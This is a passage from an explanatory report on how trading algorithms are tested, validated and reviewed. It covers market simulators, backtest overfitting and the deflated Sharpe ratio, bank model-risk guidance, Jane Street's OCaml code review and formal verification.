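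Balch and colleagues compared how prices respond to a large order in replays of recorded trading and in a simulated market. In each of 100 replays, they placed one order to buy twice the quantity on offer at the best price. The price jumped, then drifted back towards its recorded path. They also simulated a market of 100 simple traders who placed partly random orders around a noisy estimate of the share's value. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without, so that any difference came from the order. In these simulations, the price settled at a new level after the large order.

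The orders in the two experiments differed in size, so the comparison is rough. Balch and colleagues also could not establish which result was closer to the truth, because nobody can rerun a real market without the order. But the later orders in the recording were the same whatever the program did, so they largely determined the replayed price.

Replay is still useful for small orders. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) defends it as highly realistic, assuming small orders hardly affect later ones. Nagy, Frey and colleagues warn in *LOB-Bench* (2025) that this assumption fails for large or frequent orders. The fund's child orders are small but frequent, and they all push the price in the same direction.

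A rule of thumb called the square-root law gives an idea of what replay leaves out:

price change = σ × Y × √(Q/V)

Here σ is the share's usual daily price movement, Q is the size of the parent order, V is the day's trading volume, and Y is a constant that is about 0.5 in real markets. The fund wants to buy 60,000 shares of a stock that trades 1.95 million shares a day. If the stock typically moves 2% a day, the purchase raises the price by about 0.18%, or 4.4 cents. An order four times as large would raise the price twice as much.

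### How realistic simulated markets are

A simulated market can respond to a program's orders, but it may respond wrongly. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five simulators that work somewhat like language models, generating an order book's messages one after another. They inserted parent orders, each split into 100 child orders, into simulated trading in five US stocks, at a rate of about 10% of the orders that traded immediately. They then repeated each run with the inserted orders hidden from the simulator. The hidden orders still used up shares in the book, so the difference between the runs showed how much the simulated traders reacted.

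Plain replay, which the researchers included as a check, produced no systematic response. All five simulators did respond on all five stocks, but much too strongly. For shares in the chipmaker AMD, the effect was four to seventeen times the real one. An error of that size would turn the fund's 4.4 cents into 18 to 75 cents.

The effect also did not clearly fade in any of the five simulators. After a real parent order finishes, its effect on the price falls fairly soon to about two-thirds of the peak, and later to about half. In four simulators, AMD's price ended even further from where it started. It fell back in the fifth, but that simulator's prices drifted so much on their own that the fall was weak evidence of recovery.

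Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that these simulators are unsuitable for training order-execution programs, since a schedule that does well in them could do badly in a real market. That is also a good reason not to approve a program based on its results in them. The tests covered one month, one exchange and one rate of trading, so other simulators may do better.

A simulator that looks realistic may still respond unrealistically to orders. *LOB-Bench* scores simulators by comparing their output with real data on features such as the gap between bids and offers or the time between messages. Nigmatulin and colleagues found no stable relation between those scores and a realistic response to orders, and on Microsoft shares, simulators with better scores tended to respond less realistically. A reviewer should therefore ask a simulator's supplier how the simulated market responds to a large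 purchase, as well as how closely its ordinary trading resembles real trading. The reviewer should also ask about long runs, because the fund's purchase takes two hours and Nagy and colleagues found that errors grew as simulations ran on.

Another approach is to build the market's response to the algorithm's trades into the simulator. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) adds a feedback mechanism that pushes prices in the direction of recent trades and then gradually weakens. This reproduces both a large order's effect on prices and the partial reversal that follows. In the paper's case studies, a strategy's profit depended heavily on small details of execution, so one profitable run offers little reassurance. This kind of simulator also relies on its designers' beliefs about how markets respond, which may be wrong in a crisis.

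### Stress periods, real and invented

Some firms in the FCA's 2025 review tested their algorithms on past periods of market stress, some used invented scenarios, and others did both. A recorded crash has realistic detail, such as sellers who vanish in one stock and reappear in another, but it can only repeat what has already happened. Testers can go further with invented scenarios, for example by freezing the price feed while trading continues, or making a share fall 10% in one minute and recover in the next. But they tend to invent dangers they already have in mind, which are also the ones developers are most likely to have handled.

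The better firms added new market shocks to their test data soon after they happened. Others considered too narrow a range of conditions, and firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. These simulations, like a firm's other private tests, can miss dangerous interactions between several firms' algorithms.

### The best of many worthless strategies

A backtest of a strategy that decides what to buy can mislead even when every price in it is right. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats government bonds by an average of 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 8%, has a ratio of 1.

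A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but over one year luck moves its measured ratio up or down by about 1. Someone who tries many worthless strategies and keeps the best will therefore get a good ratio, a problem called backtest overfitting. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate that the best of ten will have a ratio of about 1.57 on average with one year of data. With five years of data, it takes about 45 attempts to reach a ratio of 1.

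In a worked example, they generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, at random, so that there was no pattern to find. They then tried 8,800 rules for trading once a month, varying the day to start, how long to hold, how big a loss to accept and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule, buying on the 11th business day and holding for four days, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave less than a 1% probability that its true ratio was below zero.

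The standard test went wrong because it treated the winning rule as the only one anybody had tried. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this. Their method first estimates the score that luck alone would give the best of N independent trials:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V is the variance of the trials' scores, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The method then asks how far the winner's score, SR, exceeds that threshold:

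DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

T is the number of returns, and SR and SR₀ must be calculated for the same period as each return, such as a day. γ₃ measures how lopsided the returns are, and γ₄ measures how often extreme ones occur. They lower the confidence in a strategy that usually makes a little and occasionally loses a lot.

The table applies this to the score of 1.27, assuming bell-shaped returns and trial scores that differ only by luck.

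| Independent strategies tried | Best yearly ratio expected from luck | Confidence that 1.27 beats luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 83% |
| 100 | 1.27 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 8,800 | 1.92 | 10% |

The 8,800 rules were far from independent, because holding for four days is nearly the same bet as holding for five. But even ten independent trials would bring the confidence below the usual 95% standard.

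A confidence of 95% also doesn't mean that the strategy has a 95% chance of working. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists a similar misreading among five common mistakes. Suppose ten of a firm's 1,000 ideas are good and all ten pass. If 5% of the 990 bad ones also pass, the firm approves about 50 bad strategies too, and only about one approved strategy in six is good.

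The correction needs a full record of the trials, but researchers rarely volunteer their failed ones. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that logged every strategy a language model tried. None of these strategies survived both the correction and a test on later data, but holding the market did.

In a follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) built the threshold into the search. All 16 searches without the threshold reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it reported finding nothing. About 100 trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones, so a threshold based on a plain count of trials can be much too strict.

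The threshold can also be too lenient. Adding a mediocre strategy raises the number of trials, N, but narrows the spread of the scores. After 50 trials, one more average result reduces the spread by about 1% and raises the factor that depends on N by only about a quarter of 1%, so the threshold falls. A researcher could therefore add mediocre variants to the log until a favoured strategy passed. Gençay suggests setting a minimum spread in advance or never letting the threshold fall.

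### What thirty thousand clean scenarios prove

Suppose the fund's algorithm passes 30,000 test scenarios without a failure. If it fails in a proportion p of all situations, its chance of passing n independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to -3. So the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 1 in 10,000 for this algorithm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

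If a program runs through 30,000 test scenarios without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 10,000. If it faces a million such situations a day, it could still fail 100 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million scenarios without a failure, and lowering it to one a year would take about 750 million.

The bound is a worst case, and the real rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when people base further decisions on them. They prefer estimates that also draw on whatever else is known. A broker might reasonably expect fewer failures from a small change to an algorithm that has run well for years than from a new algorithm with the same test results.

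The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent. Thirty thousand one-minute clips cover only 77 trading days, and minutes from the same day have much in common. If each day counts as only one scenario, the bound is about 4%. If the program fails a scenario and developers fix it, passing the same 30,000 scenarios on a rerun is weaker evidence than passing them the first time would have been, because the developers have adjusted the program to pass them.

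The most doubtful assumption is that the firm's test scenarios are representative of live trading. Suppose all 30,000 test scenarios come from calm days, but the program always fails in a type of panic that makes up one in 1,000 live situations. It would pass every test and then fail 1,000 times per million live situations, ten times the supposed upper bound. In practice, most of those failures would happen on the same few days.

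Adding more market panics to the tests helps find faults, but the overall pass rate then no longer estimates the pass rate in live trading. A firm can instead test calm and stressed markets separately. If the program passes 3,000 independent stress scenarios, its failure rate under stress is probably below one in 1,000. If stress makes up 1% of live trading, failures under stress then add at most one failure per 100,000 situations overall. This calculation assumes that the 1% estimate is right and that the next crisis resembles those in the tests.

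### When nobody knows the right trade

Testers can count an algorithm's failures only if they can recognise them. That is fairly easy for the fund's algorithm, which should buy 60,000 shares, pay no more than $25.20 and stay below 10% of trading. It is much harder for a strategy meant to find profitable trades that nobody has thought of, because the developers can't list the right trades in advance. If the strategy buys shares in a bakery and sells shares in an airline, testers can't easily tell whether it has discovered something or mixed up two columns of data.

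Testers can check rules that any sensible trading algorithm should obey. The algorithm should stay within its position limit and not trade suspended shares. Its trades should not change when testers rename the companies or list them in a different order. These checks would probably catch mixed-up data columns, but an algorithm can pass all of them and still choose bad trades.

Profit is an imperfect substitute for a list of right answers, because a program can make a profit in a test for the wrong reason. Gençay planted a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and fully passed the statistical corrections, because its profits in the test weren't due to luck. A strategy that uses the closing price to decide what to buy at noon has the same fault. Gençay's system prevents this by letting the language model build strategies only from an approved list of data features that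 contain no future information.

Reviewers can also ask why a strategy should work. The explanation is more useful if the developer writes it down before the backtest, because people are good at inventing reasons afterwards. Bailey and colleagues complain that researchers do this for patterns like the one on the 11th business day. An explanation written in advance also gives reviewers an intended behaviour to test against, and a single hypothesis chosen in advance needs almost no correction for luck. However, requiring an explanation means the firm will reject some strategies that work for reasons nobody understands.

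### Leaving the rest to limits and monitoring

The usual reply is that tests don't have to catch every fault. Many firms in the FCA's review combined testing with pre-trade controls and live monitoring, and some also began with small pilot trades. If the fund's algorithm fails 100 times a day and a limit caps each loss at $50, it loses at most $5,000 a day from those failures. A firm may reasonably accept that loss, especially if finding the remaining faults would mean testing millions more scenarios.

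But even if this reply is right, the reviewers have approved only how much damage the program may do in situations the tests missed, and nobody has approved what it will do there. The reviewers therefore have less control than someone who looks at an order before accepting it, although their control may be enough where the only harm is a small loss to the firm.

Limits also let slightly wrong prices through, and the limits themselves need testing, as Citigroup's disabled control showed. The FCA told firms with strong controls that they must still test properly. It found that some firms considered misconduct more thoroughly in surveillance after trading than in testing. Surveillance may catch a program whose orders mislead other traders, but those traders may already have lost money by then.

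## Independent validation and the power to refuse

Developers have usually spent months hoping their algorithm will pass its tests, which can bias their judgment of whether the results are good enough. Banks therefore have staff who did not develop a model validate it before the bank relies on it. Validation covers whether the model works as intended, where it fails and which uses are safe.

The main guidance on validation covers bank models of every kind, including those for lending and measuring risk. It was not written for trading algorithms, but it applies to any method they use that meets its definition of a model.

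### Competence, independence and standing

US bank supervisors call good criticism of models "effective challenge". *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. A reviewer therefore needs the competence to find a fault, the independence to report it, and enough standing to get it fixed or stop the release.

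A weakness in finding faults, reporting them or getting them fixed limits what the other two steps can achieve. Suppose a firm's reviewers find 80% of serious faults, report 90% of the ones they find, and get half of those fixed before release. The firm then fixes only 36% of its serious faults (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). Reviewers who found every serious fault would raise that to 45%. Giving the existing reviewers enough authority to get 90% of reported faults fixed would raise it to about 65%.

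A competent validator understands the business as well as the mathematics. A statistician who has never worked near a trading desk could check every equation in a pricing model without realising that better-informed traders will profit from its outdated quotes just after a news announcement.

Independence means that validators did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in whether it is found valid. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated independence as a way to get honest criticism, not as an end in itself. They let developers do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. They also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. Traders who use a model are a poor substitute for validators, because they seldom question results that favour them.

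Validators get their standing from explicit authority and from a boss senior enough to make others act, but they rarely have a veto. Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, validators recommend whether to approve a model and a separate committee or individual decides. Validators who are overruled should be able to appeal to the board or one of its committees. There is a case for not giving them a veto, since validators who are blamed for failures but not for lost profits would tend to refuse too much. But the arrangement works only if validators can appeal to the board over a head trader's colleagues without damaging their careers.

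### US guidance before and after April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance (Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7) with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge and the three main parts of validation. Take a model that forecasts a share's price ten seconds ahead from the balance of buy and sell orders:

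- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers ask why that balance should predict the price, and whether the data and assumptions suit the purpose. If theory offers little help, they can compare the model with others.
- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare forecasts with what happened. If the model gives a range that should contain the price 90% of the time, about 1,000 of 10,000 prices should fall outside it. If 1,600 do, the model is too confident.
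- **Ongoing monitoring:** staff keep making such comparisons after release, as products, clients and markets change.

Other parts of the guidance have become looser.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
| Models | Quantitative methods that apply theories or assumptions to make estimates | Only complex ones; excludes simple arithmetic, rule-based processes with no such theory behind them, and generative and agentic AI |
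| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Where scarce data or other limitations prevent validation | Also where the business need is urgent |
| Serious faults | Restrict the model until someone fixes them, or reject it | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it |
| Non-compliance | Examiners treated the guidance as binding | No supervisory criticism for this alone |

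A bank that uses a model early should still tell the people affected about its limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. But SR 26-2 no longer tells banks to reject a model with irreparable faults, so a validator who wants to refuse one can't cite that instruction. SR 26-2 still describes challengers as having the influence "to effect any change", which presumably includes stopping a release.

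The promise not to criticise non-compliance may weaken validators further. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, so a validator could warn a head trader that examiners would object to a release. Now the validator has to persuade the trader on the merits or show that the release would be unsafe, since supervisors can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. But a bank that spends less time documenting trivial models can spend more on dangerous ones.

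The practical change may be smaller than the wording suggests. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that Congress's audit office had judged the 2011 guidance to be legally a rule, whatever its label, and predicts that examiners will keep asking banks about their effective challenge.

The exclusion of rule-based processes matters more for trading. The program that kept buying because a developer had left out one line followed fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so it would fall outside SR 26-2. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 also leaves out. Newsroom America describes the framework as a resource for examiners rather than a new set of expectations for banks. In it, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying systems by the harm they could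 do rather than by their technical sophistication, because a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. The same reasoning applies to a simple trading algorithm.

### The British approach to rules and recalibration

SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to British banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It is broader in scope than SR 26-2. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, such as a recommendation. The PRA also wants firms to consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to complex rules that materially affect business decisions.

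The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), which responds to comments on the draft, gives electronic trading systems as an example of such complex methods because they consist of many interdependent components, and adds that these systems may even count as models. Validators might therefore review a large rule-based execution algorithm in London but not in New York.

Some models recalibrate themselves, recalculating their parameters as new data arrives. Respondents to the draft objected that automatically recalculating test results for these models would take a lot of computing and might be impractical in algorithmic trading. Their objection was reasonable, because a model that recalibrates every minute of London's trading day does so 510 times, and if a full test takes ten minutes, testing every version would take 85 hours.

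The PRA responded by merging its separate expectation for such models into its general one on model changes, so firms must still watch for small recalibrations that add up. When these recalibrations do add up, SS1/23 calls for comparing the model's output before and after them with actual outcomes. A firm could run that comparison every evening against the last approved version. This would catch a steady drift, but not a bad setting that appeared at noon and was gone by the close.

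SS1/23 is also a set of expectations rather than a licence condition. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (April 2026) clarified that firms do not have to meet these expectations to get permission to use their own capital models.

### How the FMSB adapts validation to trading

The first seven statements in the FMSB's good practice explain how to apply this kind of guidance to trading algorithms. They predate SR 26-2 and use both the 2011 definition of a model and the PRA's.

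Firms start by looking for models inside each algorithm. The FMSB defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory and produces an estimate, meaning that the output remains materially uncertain. For example, it counts a complex statistical method for estimating the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices as a model. It excludes estimating that midpoint with an exponentially weighted moving average, which blends each new price into the previous estimate, because the calculation is so simple.

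That line is convenient but a poor guide to danger. If the average gives each new price a weight of 10% and the share jumps from $25.00 to $25.10, the estimate rises by only 5.2 cents after seven trades at the new price. An algorithm quoting around that estimate would be selling almost five cents too cheaply. The 10% weight is an assumption about how fast prices change, and someone should question it.

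Next, the firm puts each model in a risk tier, which determines how deeply validators examine it. Strong controls around a model can justify a lower tier, as with the currency-pricing model, but the FMSB does not let a firm use them to avoid calling something a model. In one example that the FMSB approves of, a firm puts a high-risk pricing model in a low tier because of the controls around it, does only a limited check of the model's accuracy and concentrates on validating the controls. In another example, a firm in much the same position ignores the controls, chooses the top tier and has independent staff build alternative models for comparison. The FMSB considers this more than its statement requires and possibly a poor use of resources.

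There are good reasons to treat trading models differently. A bank can soon tell whether a price forecast that matters for a few seconds was right, but it may wait years to learn whether it misjudged a mortgage. Trading also produces plenty of data for backtests. But the FMSB concedes that an algorithm can make many trades before anyone notices an error, and that a backtest may not reflect how the market would react to a new model.

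The FMSB's advice on monitoring is more debatable. It wants firms to concentrate on material harm and less on theoretical accuracy, and it criticises an imaginary firm for rebuilding a model after accuracy alarms in a market upheaval, even though losses were small. The firm should have considered the cost of rebuilding. But if a model misprices shares in a panic without losing money, the reason may only be that the market happened to move the right way. The FMSB partly allows for this by telling firms to consider whether the error is likely to cause harm in future.

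Some FMSB members would have to pay for deeper validation, so they have an interest in a light approach. The FMSB's statement quotes the Turner Review, the British regulator's report on the 2008 financial crisis, which found that banks' risk models had ended up "providing false assurance". Controls can also give false assurance, so the FMSB is right to insist that validators test them.

### Dividing up a market-making algorithm

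A bank's algorithm might make a market in a $25 share by estimating the share's fair value, then bidding one cent below that and offering to sell one cent above. It might also lower both quotes by a cent for every 10,000 shares it holds, to attract buyers and put off sellers.

| Part | Does validation cover it? |
|---|---|
| Filter that discards prices more than 5% from the last one | No, it is a fixed rule |
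| Fair-value estimate, from the order book and related futures | Yes, under the US, British and FMSB definitions |
| Volatility forecast, which widens the quotes before large price moves | Yes, as a "feeder" model that supplies another part |
| Inventory rule of one cent per 10,000 shares | Not if traders chose the number; probably yes if a statistical model produced it |
| Rules for cancelling and replacing quotes | Not in the US; in the UK, firms should consider it if the rules are complex and important |
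| Price and position limits | They are not models, but the FMSB wants validators to test them |
| Language model that reads news and flags bad reports | Not under SR 26-2; SS1/23's definition is broad enough to include it |

Suppose a developer types a plus sign instead of a minus in the inventory rule. With 30,000 shares in hand and a fair value of $25.00, the algorithm should bid $24.96 and offer at $24.98, but it bids $25.02 and offers at $25.04. Sellers rush to accept the high bid, each further 10,000 shares the algorithm buys raises the bid by another cent, and it keeps buying until it reaches its position limit.

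The fault lies in a rule too simple to count as a model, so validators could examine the fair-value estimate and the volatility forecast for weeks and find nothing wrong with either. A test of the assembled algorithm would expose the fault within minutes. A bank should therefore use the definitions of a model to decide which parts need a statistician, but still have someone independent test the whole algorithm.

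Many firms that trade with their own money are not banks, so neither SR 26-2 nor SS1/23 applies to them. In the EU and UK they must still follow RTS 6, including its annual validation report. RTS 6 has the advantage of covering the whole trading algorithm, with no exception for simple rules. But these firms have to decide largely for themselves how much expertise and authority their reviewers need.

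### Measuring whether challenge works

Neither version of the US guidance gives figures for how often validators reject or change models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC did suggest that supervisors might look for cases in which a bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of validation. Citigroup had patchy evidence of challenge to its trading limits. This shows how challenge can lapse, but not how many losses it prevents when people do it well.

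Rejection rates are hard to interpret. If validators at one firm reject 20 of 100 models and those at another reject one, the second firm may have timid validators or better developers. Its developers may also withdraw weak models before review because they know the validators are strict, in which case the low rejection rate is a sign of success.

A firm could learn more about its reviewers by planting known faults in test copies of its models. If reviewers find 16 out of 20, their true detection rate probably lies between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but the firm could still tell real scrutiny from routine approval. The faults would have to be realistic, since reviewers may find a swapped sign but miss an unsound assumption.

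Another method is to give the same model to two teams that work separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second team caught two-thirds of the first team's faults. If it caught the same share of all the faults, there were about 15. The teams found 14 different faults in total, so about one remains. This estimate is too low when some faults are hard for everyone to spot, because neither team's list will contain them.

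### The objection from ignorance and delay

Developers often object that independent reviewers know too little. Someone who has spent a year on a strategy will understand it better than a validator who has two weeks, and trading firms innovate so much that, as the FMSB notes, there may be no standard model to compare it with. The people who know enough to criticise it properly are probably on the desk that built it. Review also delays release. If a strategy is expected to earn $20,000 a day, ten trading days of validation cost $200,000, and a rival may find the same opportunity in the meantime.

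Reviewers can know less than the developer, as long as they know enough to ask what the model assumes, what evidence supports it and what would make it fail, and to recognise a bad answer. An outsider may also notice a fault that the developer no longer sees, or remember how a similar model failed on another desk. The FMSB suggests dividing the validation among several independent groups when no one person has all the necessary knowledge. One group could check the statistics and another how the model behaves in the market.

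This reply is convincing for faults such as a reversed sign or a backtest that uses future prices. It is weaker for a strategy whose profits depend on a subtle claim about how other traders behave, which a newcomer may be unable to judge in two weeks. The reviewers may then have to report that they do not know, and the firm has to decide whether that is a reason to refuse approval.

The estimated cost of delay is also suspect, because the $20,000 a day usually comes from the developer's own backtest, which the validator is supposed to check. If luck or a fault produced the backtested profit, the delay costs nothing and may save money. But the developer can quote a precise daily loss while the validator can often offer only a doubt, so the developer will usually prevail unless the firm has given the validator real authority.

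## Code that reviewers can read: typed languages and mandatory review

Reviewers who approve a program are predicting what it will do in situations that nobody has tested. Test results support that prediction only where the live market resembles the tests, so reviewers have to work out the rest from the code. For example, a reviewer may need to know what the pension fund's algorithm does when its price feed stops. They can find the answer in minutes if it is on a single page, but if it depends on six files and on values that other parts of the program can change at any time, even the developer who wrote the code may get it wrong.

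The trading firm Jane Street chose its main programming language partly to make this kind of reading easier.

### Why Jane Street chose OCaml

Jane Street, which trades with its own money, began in 2000 with three employees. Its first systems were Excel spreadsheets with Visual Basic code. Staff copied the same code from place to place and had to update each copy by hand. After experimenting with C#, a mainstream language, the firm switched in 2005 to OCaml, which few others on Wall Street used. Minsky and Weeks (2008) explain the choice from inside the firm in *Caml trading*.

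Several of Jane Street's partners personally read almost every line of code in its core trading systems. Some had little training in programming, and OCaml was only the second language one of them had used seriously. The partners found C# hard to follow because of a feature called inheritance, which lets one piece of code reuse another's behaviour and replace parts of it. Someone who reads an instruction to send an order may then struggle to tell which of several versions will run. Jane Street's OCaml code never uses inheritance. Most values also stay fixed once set, so a reader who sees a price limit of $25.20 seldom has to check whether something else changes it later. The code is also short, which helps because people skim repetitive passages and miss bugs.

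These partners could read the code, unlike some compliance staff, and had the standing to stop a release, a combination that is rare among reviewers. They were less independent because they shared in the profits of the strategies they reviewed, but they also shared in the losses.

OCaml's compiler did little to make programs faster, so developers sometimes gave up readability for speed by duplicating code or writing it less clearly. Even so, Minsky and Weeks report that the firm could change its core systems about ten times as fast as before, with higher standards of safety. They are hardly neutral, since they had adopted the language themselves, and part of the improvement presumably came from replacing old spreadsheets with properly designed systems.

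### How static types work

Every value in a program has a type, such as number, date or text. In a statically typed language, the compiler checks before the program runs that each piece of code receives the types of value it expects. For example, it rejects code that multiplies a price by a date.

Developers can also define types of their own. Suppose a program describes each order with two yes-or-no fields, "open" and "filled". A careless line of code can set both to yes, and the program may then try to cancel an order that has already traded. In OCaml, a developer can instead write:

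```
type order =
  | Open of open_order
  | Filled of filled_order
```

An order is now either open or filled, and the program cannot record one that is both. If the code for cancelling accepts only an `open_order`, the compiler rejects any line that tries to cancel a filled one. Minsky and Weeks call this principle "make illegal states unrepresentable".

Types also help when the program changes. If a developer adds a third kind of order, such as a suspended one, the compiler flags the places where the code handles orders by kind but doesn't cover the new one, so reviewers don't have to search for them.

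Minsky and Weeks describe code review as building an informal proof that the code does the right thing, and types let the compiler do part of that proof. Types might have helped at Citigroup, where the system used a price of -1 when the real price was missing. If the price had been a type with two cases, "known" and "missing", the developers would have had to decide what the trader should see when the price was missing.

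But many trading errors involve the right type of value:

- A client enters 100% instead of 10%. Both are percentages.
- A developer types a plus sign instead of a minus in a rule for setting quotes. Both versions produce a price.
- A trader types a dollar amount into the box for index units. Separate types for units and dollars would stop the code from confusing them, but not the trader.
- An order is open in the program's records but filled at the exchange, because the report has not arrived yet.
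- The strategy is bad, and the program carries it out perfectly.

The compiler also checks only the code that developers give it, so it cannot detect old code left on a server.

### How many bugs types catch

Evidence on whether some languages lead to fewer bugs is weak. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2019) re-examined the best-known study, published by Ray and colleagues in 2014. The 2014 study covered 729 projects in 17 languages on GitHub, a website where developers share code. It counted a change as a bug fix if the description contained a word such as "error" or "fix". After adjusting for each project's age, size, number of developers and number of changes, it found that eleven languages had unusually many or few bug fixes. Functional languages, the family that includes OCaml, had slightly fewer.

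Berger and colleagues had ten professional developers check 400 of the changes, and 36% of the supposed bug fixes were something else. The word search had matched phrases such as "better error messages" and even the word "infix". The original study had also counted some translation files as TypeScript code, including files written years before TypeScript existed. After Berger and colleagues corrected for such problems, only four of the eleven languages still differed clearly from the average. C++ had about 17% more bug fixes than the average language, while Ruby, Haskell and Clojure had 8% to 14% fewer. Results for individual projects overlapped so much between languages that knowing a project's language barely helped predict its bugs.

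Even these four results don't favour static types, which C++ and Haskell have but Ruby and Clojure lack. OCaml was not in the study. In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) reject most of the criticisms and say the new analysis largely reproduced their results. But they agree that the effects are small and may not exist.

A more direct method is to take known bugs and see whether types would have exposed them. In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr randomly sampled 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. JavaScript has no static types, but two tools, Flow and TypeScript, add them. For each bug, the researchers went back to the code just before the fix, added types and checked whether the tools reported an error. Each tool caught 60 of the 400, or 15%. TypeScript would have missed 22 of its 60 without a new check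 for missing values.

The researchers knew where each bug was, which made it easier to add the right types. But they studied only bugs that had already made it into shared code, so they could not count the ones that types would have caught while a developer was still writing the code. OCaml's stricter types might also catch more. The 15% figure is therefore probably too low for a firm like Jane Street, though it is still far from 100%. Of the bugs that neither tool caught, 78% were failures to do what the specification required. An algorithm that never stops buying would belong in that group, and catching such bugs requires a reader who knows what the program is for.

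### Who has to read what

Jane Street applies its strictest rules to the systems that help send orders to the market. According to Jane Street's *Scrutinizing your code in style*, every new feature of these systems has a "seconder", a kind of co-designer who should approve it only if willing to defend it to others. Every file also has three assigned reviewers, who read the changes closely for correctness and clarity and check that the tests and documentation are adequate.

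Extra reviewers, like repeated checks on orders, help less when they are not independent. At Jane Street, the other reviewers wait until the seconder has finished, so they may read a change less carefully, knowing that a trusted colleague has already approved it.

At first, the firm did not review its other code. It came to regard this as a mistake, because parts of that code became a mess that staff later had to clean up. Tools that only display information to traders now get a lighter review, in which a seconder checks the style and whether the change is roughly sensible. If the firm later moves a file into a stricter category, reviewers must read it again from the beginning. This rule makes sense for trading firms in general, because a display tool can become dangerous when someone connects it to a program that sends orders.

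How a firm groups its changes also affects how easily reviewers can refuse one, even when they have the formal authority to do so. Jane Street used to combine many changes into one release, which took between two weeks and three months to review. Jane Street's *Patch review vs diff review revisited* says that reviewers felt pressure not to hold up everyone else's work over a small problem, and that the firm sometimes released code that wasn't ready. The firm then began to review each feature separately and to release the finished ones every week. Refusing a feature now delays only that feature, and the firm found it much easier to say no.

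Two changes that are reviewed separately can each be correct and still fail together. Suppose one developer changes the order-placing code to count in lots of 100 shares, while another adds a line that passes it the number 300, meaning 300 shares. Released together, the changes would buy 30,000 shares. Jane Street's review tool requires developers to start each feature from the latest release and to update older features, with further review if the changes conflict. This might not reveal the error, since the two developers may have edited different files. Using separate types for shares and lots would reveal it, because the combined program would not compile.

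Jane Street's accounts of these procedures come from staff who helped design them and who measure success mainly by how quickly code reaches release. The accounts don't show how many faults reviewers caught. Review also spreads knowledge of the code, which matters for approval because someone else at the firm can still explain what a program does if its author leaves.

### Proving what an algorithm cannot do

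Formal verification goes further than types by proving mathematically that a program obeys a rule in every possible case. Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Creating Safe and Fair Markets*, argue that trading firms and exchanges should adopt it, as makers of computer chips and aircraft software have. Their company sells a verification tool called Imandra.

Take the rule that the pension fund's algorithm must never buy more than the client ordered. Let F be the number of shares it has bought, O the number in its open orders and P the size of the parent order. The algorithm obeys the rule if this always stays true:

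F + O ≤ P

F and O start at zero. When an open order trades, shares move from O to F, and the total, F + O, stays the same. When the algorithm cancels an order, O falls. The total can rise only when the algorithm sends a new order, so if the code first checks that the order won't raise the total above P, the rule holds after any number of events.

If a developer leaves out that check, a verification tool can produce a counterexample in which the algorithm buys 300 shares 200 times and then sends another order. If the fault took 200 seconds to appear, 30,000 one-minute tests would all miss it.

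But the proof applies only to the algorithm's own records. If the algorithm misses a fill when its connection fails, F is too low, and the fund can end up with too many shares even though the proof is valid. Someone has to think of lost messages and include them in the model.

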